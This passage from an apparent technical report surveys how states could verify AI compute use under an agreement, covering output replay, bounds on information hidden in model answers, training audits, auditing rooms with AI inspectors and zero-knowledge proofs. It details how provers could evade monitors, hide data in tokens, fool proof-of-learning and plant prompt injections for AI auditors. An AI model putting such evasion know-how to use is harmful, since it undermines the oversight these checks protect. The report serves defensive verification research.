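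Shielding, filters and sensors for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost roughly $12–52 million, not counting guards, inspectors and the hardware that inspectors destroy. Taking ten racks apart would cost $40 million each time, so a single inspection could cost as much as all of that equipment. Monthly inspections would cost more than 4% of the price of the site's racks each year.

Containing pods used in large training runs would also cost more than the headline figure. Each pod would need hundreds of fast transceivers to re-send the light at its boundary, which by the survey's estimate would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. If that is too expensive, the verifier could monitor many links with one sensor that switches among them at random.

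Nobody has tested the whole arrangement in a data center. The survey recommends that the parties to an agreement build a prototype and let specialists attack it before relying on it. If there were no time for that, the verifier could start by defending against the fast channels that a prover could exploit without hiding any hardware, mainly radio emissions from standard parts and signals on power lines. It could then add the other defenses as factories produced them.

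A European project may provide some of the first evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The institute will organize attacks on the system, including hidden channels and physical tampering. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has not yet reported any results.

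Lucid Computing acknowledges that the test's sixteen GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster contains, and that hidden channels will be smaller but still present. The company does not consider the system good enough for a treaty. The design also relies mainly on attestation, power readings and controls on network traffic, so a good result would provide little evidence about whether metal enclosures and added noise could contain a hall full of racks.

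The same plan cites a progress tracker by Amodo Design, which rates physical security and audits as "not on track". It gives the same rating to methods for ensuring that taps are installed correctly, although the algorithms for checking recorded work have advanced considerably.

Even perfect walls would not stop a prover from hiding information in the model's answers, which are supposed to leave the building.

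## Re-running declared work to see whether it explains the record

The verifier can't block the model's answers, because customers are supposed to receive them, and a network tap records altered answers as well as genuine ones. The verifier therefore has to check answers by replay, which means re-running the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output. If the declared model could give only one answer to the recorded question, and the record contains that answer, the prover could not have hidden anything in it.

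On real chips, though, the same request doesn't always give the same answer. Some researchers accept small deviations and try to limit what the operator could hide in them, while others try to reproduce the original calculation bit for bit.

### What a matching replay establishes

A match shows that a particular model produces a particular output from a particular input. For that one request, it establishes whether the declared work happened as declared (question 1.A), but not whether the work was allowed (question 1.B). If Horinger's log accurately listed a forbidden model, a replay with that model's weights would still match.

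A match is also weak evidence of how much computing the job took. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could declare more computation than it performed, so that idle chips would appear busy and could be used for hidden work. The outputs could still be correct, so the verifier would need other evidence of what the chips were doing.

Replay takes less computing than the original work. A model generates its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed in the question and answer together and get the model's prediction for every position in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that chips often process three to five times as many tokens per second this way. In a single pass, the model also predicts each token from the recorded words before it, so one small difference doesn't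 spoil the rest of the comparison. If the verifier generated a new answer and it began "the cat sat beside" instead of "the cat sat on", everything afterward would differ too.

### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software then draws the next token at random, favoring those with high scores. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that determines all of them, so a verifier who has the seed can easily repeat the draws.

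The scores are harder to repeat. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum, 100.4, rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again gives 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

AI chips keep more digits than this, but they also add many numbers in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the operator divides the model among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The batch size changes from moment to moment as customers come and go.

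The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't affect the choice of token. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt through a Qwen model 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

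*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens failed to match in honest replays on four open models. Because answers contain many tokens, 41–87% of answers had at least one mismatch. A verifier who treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse an honest prover within the first few checks.

### Accepting small deviations

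In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published a check that measures how large each mismatch is. Many AI services choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate token's score and taking the one with the highest total. The verifier uses the seed to generate the same random numbers, adds them to its own scores, and compares the highest total with the total for the recorded token.

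Suppose the verifier's winning token has a total of 12.31. Rounding could easily explain the gap if the recorded token's total is 12.30, but almost certainly not if it is 9.00. The check averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and used about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To simulate a substitution, a compressed version that stored each weight in only 4 bits took the place of the declared model. After 300 tokens, the check distinguished the two with a score above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes took up to several thousand tokens to detect.

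The check worked less well when honest runs came from a mixture of chip types. For the largest model, honest results varied so much that the check could no longer reliably detect a small change in how randomly the software drew tokens. Detection became reliable again when the verifier used the same type of chip and software as the prover. Karvonen and colleagues also found that switching from one popular program for running models to another changed the results about as much as a mild form of compression does. They conclude that whoever runs the check has to decide which differences are acceptable. Rival states would have to negotiate this.

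A variant of the check needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. The prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and the verifier compares it with its own. A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text but not that the model generated it, so the verifier still has to check the tokens.

Both versions could also flag honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Under an agreement, a bug like this would cause mismatches across a whole service.

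Karvonen and colleagues' approach has not been tested with speculative decoding, a common way of serving models in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. They expect it to work there too, but each version of speculative decoding would need a modified check and might require extra records.

### How much could still leak

A tolerant check leaves the prover some choice of tokens, and each choice can carry hidden information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information these choices can carry. The calculation was made for a hacker who controls a company's server and hides the company's model weights in ordinary answers, but it also applies to a prover hiding results from a verifier.

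The number of tokens the verifier would accept at each position in an answer limits how much hidden information that position can carry. If only one token is acceptable, the position can carry none, and if two are acceptable, it can carry one bit. Without a check, the sender could choose any of the roughly 152,000 tokens in a Qwen model's vocabulary, which would carry about 17 bits. Adding up the limits for all positions gives an upper limit on what an accepted answer could hide, whatever method the sender uses.

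The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would make stealing the weights more than 200 times slower. The paper reports the false-alarm rate for this result inconsistently, as less than 1 in 100 in the summary and 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions.

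The limit holds only if the attacker has no other route out and cannot predict which answers the verifier will check. The verification server must also be trustworthy, and nobody may tamper with the log of questions, answers and seeds. A company can try to arrange all this in its own data center. Between hostile states, containment, commitments and random challenges would have to secure the same conditions against the data center's owner.

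#### Unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a system whose whole purpose is to set this kind of limit. When the verifier challenges an output, the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well. Any part the computation fails to predict is unexplained and could be a message. The design has not yet been built, but a prototype is planned.

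In information theory, if the declared computation gives a token a probability of *p*, that token conveys −log₂(*p*) bits. A token with a 99% probability conveys about 0.01 bits, one with a 50% probability conveys 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 conveys about 10 bits.

#### Forty megabits a second

Cankaya and colleagues used Rinberg and colleagues' result to estimate what could still leak from a large site through their gateway:

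1. The remaining leak is 0.5% of 17 bits, or roughly 0.1 bits per token.
2. A site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, produces 400 million tokens a second.
3. At 0.1 bits each, these tokens could carry 40 million hidden bits a second, or 40 Mbit/s.
4. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a model of that size could leave in 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

Without the check, the same site could send the terabyte out in about 20 minutes. The check slows this 200-fold, but that gives little protection when a site produces this much text. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that their check would delay a theft by more than 200 days, but they assumed far less traffic. Delay also does little to stop short hidden results from getting out, because a plan or a piece of code would take much less than a second to send at 40 Mbit/s.

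The estimate is a worst case, because it assumes every accelerator is busy and the prover manipulates every answer. Even so, Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining gap by orders of magnitude. Capping physical leaks at a few thousand bits a second would achieve little if the answers could carry thousands of times as much.

#### Catching a slow leak

The verifier may notice a leak long before it reaches the theoretical limit, because manipulated answers tend to contain more mismatches than honest ones. But Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token that the earlier method classifies as dangerous. This rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of their simulated series of 250 honest answers.

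Their own method first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. It then accumulates evidence across answers and raises an alarm only when large mismatches have been too frequent for too long. If the measurements from honest runs still apply, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%. A change in the serving software or in the questions customers ask could invalidate those measurements.

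The method caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. In a treaty, however, the prover runs the servers and would know the seed, which lets an attacker imitate honest errors more closely. Against attackers who knew the seed, the method worked on two of the four models, and only at the higher leak rates. It caught almost none of them on the other two, which were mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only part of the network, and most frontier models now have this design.

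One of these two was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 0.1-bit estimate. An attacker leaking 0.03 bits per token from it escaped detection in every series of 250 answers. At Cankaya and colleagues' site, that rate would be about 12 Mbit/s, or a terabyte in less than eight days. A verifier at a real site could examine far more than 250 answers, but nobody has shown that this would be enough to detect the leak.

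### Reproducing every bit

If the verifier could repeat the original rounding exactly, it would need no tolerance. It would accept only one answer to each question, and the 40 Mbit/s would fall toward zero. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents evidence that exact repetition is usually possible with ordinary software at full speed.

The argument depends on distinguishing results that are truly random from results that depend on unrecorded conditions. Some programs let parallel calculations add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and nobody can repeat that order later. Most programs for running AI models instead add numbers in an order that is fixed for given conditions, such as the batch size, so their results seem random only because those conditions weren't recorded.

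Cankaya re-ran open models from five families (Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM) under fixed conditions on rented NVIDIA chips, usually with inputs of about 10,000 tokens. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different units of the same chip in different companies' data centers. The exceptions were some models that stored their weights as small integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Cankaya traced the problem to a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

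A verifier would therefore need a record of:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the prover used
- how the prover divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change while a model is in service. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number per step, or a little more if the chips process new questions and generate answers in the same step. The verifier doesn't need to know what the other customers in the batch wrote, because in Cankaya's tests only the number of customers affected the result.

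#### Replay without the prover's chips

The verifier could replay the work on the same type of chip as the prover, but it might not trust that chip or be able to get one. So Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors. The program reproduces how each chip groups its additions. For functions that the chip approximates, such as exponentials, it looks up the chip's results in tables that Cankaya recorded from real hardware.

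Cankaya tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. In one test, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers in one part of the model. Its predictions matched the results of an open NVIDIA math library on every chip and input length tested. They also matched those of the closed library that standard software uses, at every length on two chip types and at 250 tokens or more on the H100. At 100 tokens on the H100, the program got 38% of the numbers in one step wrong because the closed library had switched to a secret routine. Most tests covered single parts of the model, but a complete pass also matched on the A100, an older NVIDIA chip.

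Imitating a chip in software is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a random sample. Checking 3,200 requests a day is enough to detect a 0.1% violation rate with 96% probability. For a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, Cankaya estimates that this would take the raw computing power of about three large server processors. Imitating the chip would take at least ten times as much, or about 30 processors. A pessimistic case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, would need at least 2,750 processors.

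#### What the rounding reveals

Exact replay also lets the verifier use rounding errors as evidence. Different chips, software and batch sizes leave different patterns in the last digits, so a match to the last bit supports the prover's claims about all three. If the prover had processed extra, undeclared requests in the same batch, for example, the last digits in the record could differ from those in the replay.

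Approximate replay loses much of this evidence. When Cankaya replayed work from one generation of NVIDIA chips on another, changing the compression format produced differences more than 20 times as large as those caused by switching chips, but changing the batch size produced no detectable difference.

Some developers have removed the effect of batch size on the output by always adding numbers in the same order. An earlier version, by Thinking Machines Lab, reduced the chips' throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports that its V4 model does it with minimal loss. Removing the effect simplifies replay because the prover no longer has to record the batch size, but the verifier can then no longer detect a false batch size from the output. Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

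#### How close this is to frontier use

The best evidence that exact repetition can work at frontier scale is DeepSeek-V4, a large commercial model that runs on fully repeatable software. Cankaya's repeated runs also included some large open models. The other methods were tested on smaller models, with up to 30 billion weights for Karvonen and colleagues and for Rinberg and colleagues, and 4 billion for Cankaya's imitation of the chips. None of these studies audited a live frontier service whose operator was trying to cheat.

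All of Cankaya's tests used NVIDIA chips. Other researchers have studied the rounding in AMD's chips in a similar way, and Cankaya expects the method to carry over. It would still need testing on Huawei's Ascend chips before anyone could rely on it at a site like Horinger.

Even exact replay would accept any text the declared model is built to produce. Rinberg and colleagues note that their check offers no protection if a model reveals its weights as part of its intended behavior. The prover's answer would match the replay perfectly, and only examining the model or the text could expose the leak.

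### Re-running training

Inference consists of many short jobs that a verifier can check one by one. A large training run is a single job that can last for months, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so researchers divide it at checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and anything else needed to continue from that point. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

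Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) built it into one of the first detailed plans for monitoring AI training between governments. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory for inspectors to collect. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had led to that snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply. The plan relied on the chips to save accurate snapshots, which later designs for hostile states try to avoid.

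Proof-of-learning turned out to be weak. The check has to tolerate rounding differences, and other researchers soon found practical ways to pass it without doing the training. Researchers have since tried to fix several parts of it in newer schemes.

#### Choosing the segments

*SciCheck* (2026) is a scheme for scientists who want to check one another's training runs. The trainer divides the run into short segments and hashes their checkpoints together at the end of each pass through the data. A public source of randomness, such as the next entry in a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will re-run. Because the selection comes after the hashing, the trainer can't know in advance which segments need to be genuine. The trainer also doesn't have to store the whole run, because it can delete the segments that weren't selected.

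Sampling works less well for training than for inference if a single altered segment could do serious harm, for example by planting a hidden behavior in the model. If a run has 10,000 segments and one is altered, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding it.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to reduce this problem by taking a quick fingerprint of the weights after every update and linking the fingerprints in a chain. A cheater then has to keep the chain unbroken. They prove that any change preserving the fingerprint must alter many of the weights, so it is easier to detect when the verifier re-runs that step. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long with fingerprinting.

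They mainly aim to make published research more trustworthy, and their practical version relies on a scrambled program that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. A state with full control of the machines would have a good chance of defeating such a program.

#### How close is close enough

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better way to tell rounding from cheating. It compares gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, rather than the weights, because later steps in the calculation can shrink the traces of cheating. The method first runs the declared training honestly on different chips to measure how much the gradients normally vary. During an audit, any difference larger than that counts as a violation.

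In tests on language, image and other models with ten GPUs, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments when the training setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when parts of it changed. It stopped every attack tested. One was designed to stay within the allowed range and had succeeded against proof-of-learning, but under this check it could not change the model's behavior as intended. Auditing added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial honest runs.

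The scheme is for a customer who pays another company to adapt an existing model, and it assumes that most of the auditors are honest. It is meant to catch only those departures from the declared training that show up in the gradients.

A frontier model may also be too large for the auditing computers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by layers of the model as well as by training steps. The auditor can then re-run a few layers over a few steps, using the recorded values at the edges of that block. Jin, Zhang and colleagues designed this method for audits inside a trusted execution environment, so it shares that environment's weaknesses when the operator is a state.

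#### Finding the disputed step

When two runs of the same training job give different results, someone has to find out which one is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, do this without repeating the whole job. Two companies carry out the same training, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement:

1. Each company sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
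2. The companies repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before it, saving more checkpoints, until they have found the exact step where they diverged.
3. They compare hashes for each operation within that step, such as a single multiplication of two tables of numbers.
4. The referee performs the first disputed operation itself and sees which company got it wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. If at least one company is honest, the referee always gets the right result.

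The method needs results that match exactly on different chips, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order. The software slowed a model with 1 billion weights by about 60%. Having two companies do the same work at least doubles the cost, which would be hard to accept for a frontier training run. In Cankaya's worst case, a second domestic company would also be colluding.

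#### The distance to frontier training

None of these studies re-ran part of a frontier training run and compared it with the original. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, is more than 300 times as large as the biggest model Liu and Sharma tested. Large runs also spread each step over thousands of chips, and some common training software combines the chips' results in an unpredictable order, so Cankaya's exact replay covers only inference. Cankaya points out that repeatable alternatives exist, which removes this obstacle, and that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and errors easier to trace.

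All these checks also require giving the auditing computers the prover's most valuable secrets, because repeating even a few steps of training requires the weights, the data and the training code. Su and colleagues' scheme does not keep the data private once an audit begins.

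## Examining confidential records without revealing them

Suppose American officials challenge one of the hashes from Horinger. To check the record behind it, a computer must process the readable text, the model's weights and perhaps part of Huawei's code. The Americans can't rely on Huawei's computer alone, because Huawei could make it report a false result, but a computer under American control could copy the weights. The two sides can't agree on a single machine either, because neither can rule out a backdoor in a chip complex enough to run an AI model.

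*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to repeat the computation under these conditions. In the two physical arrangements, one side's machines do the work inside an enclosure that the other side controls. In the third, the prover uses a zero-knowledge proof instead of an enclosure. This is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data.

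Cankaya's main plan is to put computers from both sides in one room and release a result only if the computers agree. The backup plan is to use zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

### Inside the auditing environment

This room, the auditing environment, holds at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters use different hardware, software and supply chains, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. At Horinger, a challenge would go like this:

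1. The verifier names a hash and sends it into the room over a one-way link.
2. Huawei supplies the recorded data behind the hash, the matching entries from its manifest, and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the batch size.
3. Optical splitters give every cluster the same input.
4. Each cluster hashes the data to confirm that it matches, rebuilds the original files from the network packets, and compares them with the manifest.
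5. Each cluster replays the declared work.
6. Each cluster checks whether the work followed the rules.
7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves over a link that both sides can watch, after the same kind of re-timing as the hashes from the taps.

If there is no violation, the verifier may get back only the hash it sent in. If there is one, the verdict can identify the suspicious data by hash without including the data itself. Such a short, fixed format leaves almost no room for a hidden message, and it lets very different machines produce exactly the same output.

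Unlike the taps, the room's computers have to run AI models and any checking programs the two sides add later, which gives an attacker more software to exploit. To compensate, Cankaya relies on the room's isolation, the comparison between clusters and the tiny output.

A check can also stop early. If the record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the challenge. If the replay gives a different output, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate.

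Requiring the clusters to agree protects the prover, because a rigged American cluster can't send out a message on its own. But it also lets either side block a finding. If Huawei's cluster didn't confirm a real violation, the verifier would learn only that the clusters had disagreed. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, but the verifier would have a dispute about whose machine had failed instead of a clear finding.

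Cankaya has not yet decided where the verifier's end of the link should be. If it is far from the site, the prover might block hashes or verdicts on their way out. The taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes they have produced, which would reveal any that went missing.

### Directing a fast chip without trusting it

Each party's cluster replays a large model on a fast commercial accelerator controlled by a small trusted device. Cankaya calls the device the instructor and the accelerator the executor. The instructor withholds the recorded result so that the executor can't copy it. This result can be text or, as in Cankaya's example, a set of intermediate numbers that the model calculated while writing an answer. The instructor also does simple jobs such as reading file headers and confirming that both sides have signed a program before it runs.

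Withholding the recorded result prevents a compromised executor from faking a match, but the executor can still cause a false mismatch by returning wrong numbers. Withholding also works only where there is a recorded result to compare. No record contains the right answer to whether a conversation served a forbidden purpose, so an executor could return "no" without processing the text. For questions like this, the verifier has to rely on the comparison between clusters.

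Cankaya expects that engineers could build nearly all of this from ordinary commercial parts, though the instructor may need a custom FPGA.

### Precedents for releasing only a verdict

Cankaya points to two nuclear warhead inspection systems that also release only a verdict. CIVET analyzes radiation measurements from the warhead and gives the inspectors only a "go" or "no go" result. The two sides developed its software together, and it runs on simple hardware that both can inspect completely. TRIS does a similar job with custom hardware built for a single operation on a compressed version of the measurements.

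An AI auditing environment can also take in secret data and release only an agreed verdict, but it cannot use hardware as simple as CIVET's. Two rivals can inspect all of CIVET because it does so little, whereas an auditing environment needs chips with billions of transistors and programs that change whenever the rules change.

TrustGuard, a research prototype from computer security, is technically closer. A small device called a sentry sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The processor reports each step of its work to the sentry, which repeats the arithmetic, checks the contents of memory with cryptographic codes, and releases an output only after everything it depends on has passed these checks. The developers tested the design in simulation and built a sentry on an FPGA from 3,543 lines of hardware code. According to Cankaya, that is short enough for engineers to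 prove it correct mathematically.

TrustGuard shows that a simple device, called the sentry, can control what a much more complicated processor sends out. But everyone has to trust the sentry, and the sentry has to keep a key secret from the processor. Rival states would not agree on a sentry, so Cankaya replaces it with several machines that check one another.

There is less evidence for that part. SAFER PATH spreads a program over many untrusted processors under the control of a small trusted one. Its security depends on using different kinds of processors, but the prototype had 30 identical ones on a single chip. Aircraft, railway and spacecraft systems also compare the results of several computers before acting on them, mainly to catch accidental faults. A deliberate attack might affect every computer in the same way at once, which accidental faults rarely do.

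### Judging whether the work was allowed

Replay can show that a declared model produced a recorded answer, but the clusters must still check whether the rules allowed it (question 1.B). Some rules are easy to check. For example, a computer can check whether a model is on the approved list by comparing the hash of the model's weights with the hashes on the list, and every honest machine will get the same result.

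Other rules require judgment, such as deciding what a conversation was for, what kind of data went into a training run, or whether a new model should be on the approved list. Internet platforms have moderated content automatically for decades, but keyword filters often miss the meaning of a text, especially when its author is trying to get past them. Cankaya would use AI inspectors, language models that read the record and return a verdict.

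Anthropic already uses an AI system called Clio to study how customers use its Claude models, and Anthropic's staff see only general summaries. Clio has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic does not let it trigger enforcement automatically. The stakes would be higher under an agreement between states, because an inspector's verdict could start an international dispute.

Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector for a different kind of evidence, readings of a chip's power use, activity, memory, clock speed and temperature. They asked a Claude model to work out from these readings whether the chip was training a model or running one, and how large the model was. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and the readings that supported the verdict. These questions have definite answers, unlike the question of what a conversation was for.

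#### An inspector that answers true or false

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested a system of three AI agents for inspecting confidential files. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question into smaller ones. The auditor requests files from the prover's agent, reads them, and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The prover must commit to a hash of every file before the audit begins, so it can't change a file afterward.

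Restricting each answer to one of four options limits what the verifier can learn. Each answer reveals at most 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, less than a third of a typical encryption key. But that limit applies to a single session, and four sessions could reveal 320 bits, more than a whole key. Cankaya worries about leaks of even a few bits, so a treaty would probably need a much lower limit.

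Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it. When the verifier's agent had the right paper, it concluded "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. Rowstron checked the other five, and the inspector seemed to be right. One project's source files, for example, were little more than empty outlines. When the agent had a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly concluded "no" all 42 times.

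The system was less consistent on matters of opinion. Three more questions were about whether the code looked complete and tested, was good enough for real use, and had correct cryptography. The answers should not have depended on which paper the agent had, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases.

A second AI tool, with full access to the code, disagreed with 11 of the original answers to these three questions. In one case, the inspector had reported insecure homemade cryptography, but the second tool found none. Both tools used Google's Gemini models, so they may also have made some of the same mistakes.

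This inconsistency would cause trouble in an auditing environment, where the clusters have to agree. Clusters with different inspectors would often disagree on borderline cases, and each disagreement would require an investigation. If they all used the same inspector, a text that got past the inspector in one cluster would get past it in all of them.

A prover could also hide instructions to the auditor in its files, an attack known as prompt injection. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text away from the auditor without making the audit worse. The system instead keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, which could later prove that someone had tried to manipulate the auditor. The verifier can also ask whether the files contain such instructions. The record might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but the prover keeps it, and a hostile state would have little reason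 to hand it over.

The test did not give the files the protection a real audit would need. Rowstron's computer only imitated a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sent material from the files to a Gemini model over the internet. In an audit between rival states, the model would have to run inside the room. Rowstron's design relies on the trusted execution environment to protect both sides, although Cankaya thinks the software could work without it.

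Cankaya lists the accuracy of AI inspectors and their resistance to manipulation as open problems. Inspectors also may not improve as quickly as the AI systems they judge. The hardest task may be examining a finished model for hidden behavior, which is the fallback until states can verify training itself. A reader of Cankaya's draft argued that inspectors' flags would be most ambiguous in this task.

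### Proving a computation without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, Huawei would prove that it knows secret numbers, including the model's weights, that produce a given public result when put through a given public calculation. No American device would have to handle Huawei's secrets.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main components of such proofs for AI models. Commitments fix the weights and intermediate results. Lookup tables handle functions that are awkward to express as sums and products. Most of an AI model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, where each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

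Suppose the prover claims that the four numbers 0, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 11. These are the values of 2*a* + 3*b* + *ab* when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the cases for *b* and sends what remains, 5*a* + 3. The verifier tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 7, which makes 5*a* + 3 equal to 38. The prover puts *a* = 7 into the original formula and sends 10*b* + 14. The verifier tries *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 and gets 14 + 24 = 38, as expected.
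3. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 5, which makes 10*b* + 14 equal to 64. It then checks the original formula once, at *a* = 7 and *b* = 5: 14 + 15 + 35 = 64.

If the prover had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step. Two different expressions of this kind have the same value for at most one choice of *a*, so a random choice would almost certainly expose the lie. Real systems choose *a* from a very large range, about 2²⁵⁴ numbers in one case. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds.

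In a real proof, the verifier doesn't see the original formula. For the last check, the prover reveals a single value and shows that it is consistent with the commitment. The prover also adds random numbers to its messages so that they reveal nothing else.

#### What 100 GPUs could check in a day

Zero-knowledge proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) was the first to apply them to a language model with 13 billion weights. One Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to produce the proof for a text of 2,048 tokens. The proof was 188 kilobytes long and took about 4 seconds to check. The prover also had to commit to the weights, which took about 16 minutes but is needed only once per model.

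It would be hopeless to prove every request at that speed, but a verifier needs only a random sample. Cankaya worked out what the 2024 system could achieve:

1. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day.
2. One hundred GPUs can produce about 10,800.
3. By the sampling formula, if all 10,800 proofs are valid, the verifier can rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

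| GPUs producing proofs | Proofs per day | Violation rate that a clean day rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | above 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,080 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | 10,800 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

In Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs are 0.05% of the total. They would check about one request in 1.6 million.

Proofs for larger models take longer, but the time grows more slowly than the model's size. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a model with 13 billion weights took about ten times as long as one about 100 times smaller, with 125 million. Cankaya assumes that this pattern continues for models another 100 times larger, in which case the same guarantee would take 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. This extrapolates to models with more than a trillion weights, while the largest model in Xia and colleagues' survey of published proofs has 31 billion.

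#### Costs in 2026

Xia and colleagues collected the overheads reported for newer systems. These systems use different hardware and security settings, so the figures show only the general range.

| System | What it proves | Reported cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | One pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | 21.8 seconds | CPU server |
| zkAgent | 512 tokens of text from GPT-2 | 0.3 seconds per generated token | CPU server |
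| DeepProve | Text from Gemma 3, with 270 million weights | Up to 86 tokens per minute | CPU server |
| Attestable's prover | Text from Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second | One H100 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a model with up to 13 billion weights | Up to 249 seconds | One A100 |

Attestable's prover is by far the fastest. It gains speed by working directly with 8-bit whole numbers, which AI chips handle well. At 53 tokens per second, it would prove 2,048 tokens in about 39 seconds instead of 803, even though the model is more than twice as large. By Cankaya's method, 100 H100s could then produce about 220,000 proofs a day and rule out violation rates above roughly 0.0014%.

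Research code can be much slower than the published figures suggest. When Xia and colleagues ran a later public version of zkLLM, one layer of a model with 7 billion weights took 47.8 seconds. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice as long as Sun and colleagues reported for a larger model. The two tests used different software versions and different GPUs, so the times are not directly comparable. At the slower speed, Cankaya's 100 GPUs would be enough to rule out violation rates above about 0.053%.

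Xia and colleagues also found a more serious problem in that version. It did not tie the proof to the weights' values, so a proof could still pass after someone changed the weights. The fault is in the code, not the underlying method, but a verifier who relied on that code could not have told an approved model from an altered one.

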